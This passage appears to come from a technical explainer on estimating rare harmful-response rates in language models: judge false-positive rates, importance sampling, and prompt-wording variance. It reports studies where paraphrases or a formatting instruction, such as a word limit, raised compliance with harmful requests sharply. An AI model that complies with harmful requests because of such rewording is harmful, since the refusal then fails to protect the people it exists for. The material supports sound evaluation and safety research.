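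To estimate p to within 10%, the evaluator would need to know f to within 0.00001, which takes about 10 million human-checked harmless responses when f is 0.001. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem in monitoring online content. When 0.1% of items violate policy, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flagged items false positives. Its validation budgets therefore go mainly towards checking harmless items.

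Having people review every flagged response usually takes less work. With 235,000 responses from each model, the judge in the example flags about 540 in total, of which about 70 are truly harmful. If the reviewers are accurate and do not know which model wrote each response, their review removes the false positives without an estimate of f, but it does not recover harmful responses that the judge missed. If the judge misses half of them at p = 0.0001, a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 unflagged responses to find one.

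Importance sampling needs fewer responses but is more sensitive to each wrong label. Suppose half of the proposal's draws are harmful and the other half are harmless responses from the original model, each with a weight of about 2. In a run of 500 draws, the same judge has a 22% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of the 250 harmless responses. Each such error adds 2/500 = 0.004 to the estimate, 40 times the true p of 0.0001.

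### When judge errors cancel

Kaplan argues that a judge with constant blind spots and biases can still detect a change, because its errors cancel when it scores the model before and after. The formula makes clear how far this holds. If r and f are the same for both models, subtracting the two flagged shares gives

(r − f) · [p(θ₁) − p(θ₀)].

The false positives cancel in the difference but not in the log-ratio shift, as the 9% rise in the example shows. The sign of the difference is correct as long as r exceeds f. By contrast, with f = 0, a judge that misses 20% of harmful responses from both models makes the difference 20% too small but leaves the ratio unchanged.

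None of this holds if fine-tuning changes the judge's error rates. Suppose p stays at 0.0001 but f rises from 0.001 to 0.0011, perhaps because a medical fine-tune mentions drug doses more often and the judge misclassifies some of those mentions as harmful advice. The flagged share rises by 0.0001, as it would if p had doubled. If f instead falls to 0.0009 while p doubles, the flagged share stays the same. Drawing more responses narrows the confidence interval but does not remove this error.

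Checking whether f has changed is as hard as measuring the shift. Detecting a rise from 0.001 to 0.0011 takes about 1.6 million human-checked harmless responses from each model. The null test cannot detect such a change because it compares a model with itself, so the judge's errors are the same on both sides.

Fiedler measures how a judge's errors differ between models using Youden's J, which is r − f and equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, J was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. In the biology case study, applying one shared correction to both models gave a confidently negative estimate of the difference in accuracy, although the true difference was positive. A model and its fine-tuned version should usually be more alike than these two, but Fiedler recommends measuring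 J for each model before sharing a correction.

Fine-tuning can also produce answers that fit none of the judge's categories. Kaplan's classifier had to label every reply, including ones that misunderstood the question. Excluding those replies did not change the main findings, but three marginal results, including a 6-point effect of risky financial advice on Qwen, no longer differed clearly from zero.

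### The wording and choice of prompts

An evaluator who draws a million responses to one prompt learns p for that prompt and very little about others. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful queries, none meant to get around safety training, and estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each paraphrase. The estimates often differed by several orders of magnitude between paraphrases of the same query. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimated probability was 0.0002 when the prompt asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes and 0.45 when it asked how such beliefs can be "most potently spread".

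Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect, so direct sampling is a useful check. Angell and colleagues drew 100 ordinary samples for each of 100 queries, using both the original wording and the paraphrase with the highest estimate.

| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, original wording | Queries with a harmful answer, riskiest paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
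| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

With differences this large, a few prompts can dominate the average. If one wording of the xenophobia query had a probability of 0.45 and the other 25 each had a probability of 0.0002, the average over all 26 would be about 0.0175, nearly 90 times the probability for the original wording.

The choice of prompts can therefore limit precision more than the number of responses does. Suppose the base-10 logarithm of p is normally distributed over prompts with a standard deviation of 1, so that p typically varies tenfold in either direction. The relative variance between prompts is about 200. With 30 prompts, the relative error in the average is about 260%, even if the evaluator knows p exactly for each one. Reducing it to 10% takes about 20,000 prompts. For a fixed total number of responses, drawing one response to each of many prompts is better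 than drawing many responses to a few.

Using the same prompts before and after fine-tuning removes this error only if training multiplies p by about the same factor on every prompt. If training doubles p on some prompts and halves it on others, the measured shift depends mostly on the few riskiest prompts in the set. The change can also be confined to one style of request. According to Kaplan, the rate of misaligned answers in Dickson's experiments doubled when the prompt asked for a structured data format.

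Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found a clearer case in OLMo 2 7B, with no deliberately harmful training data. They used 120 harmful requests, with 100 responses to each, to compare the model before and after a stage of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. After this stage, compliance rose sharply when the request included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. Without the instruction, both versions refused, so an evaluator who tested only the plain requests would have seen almost no shift.
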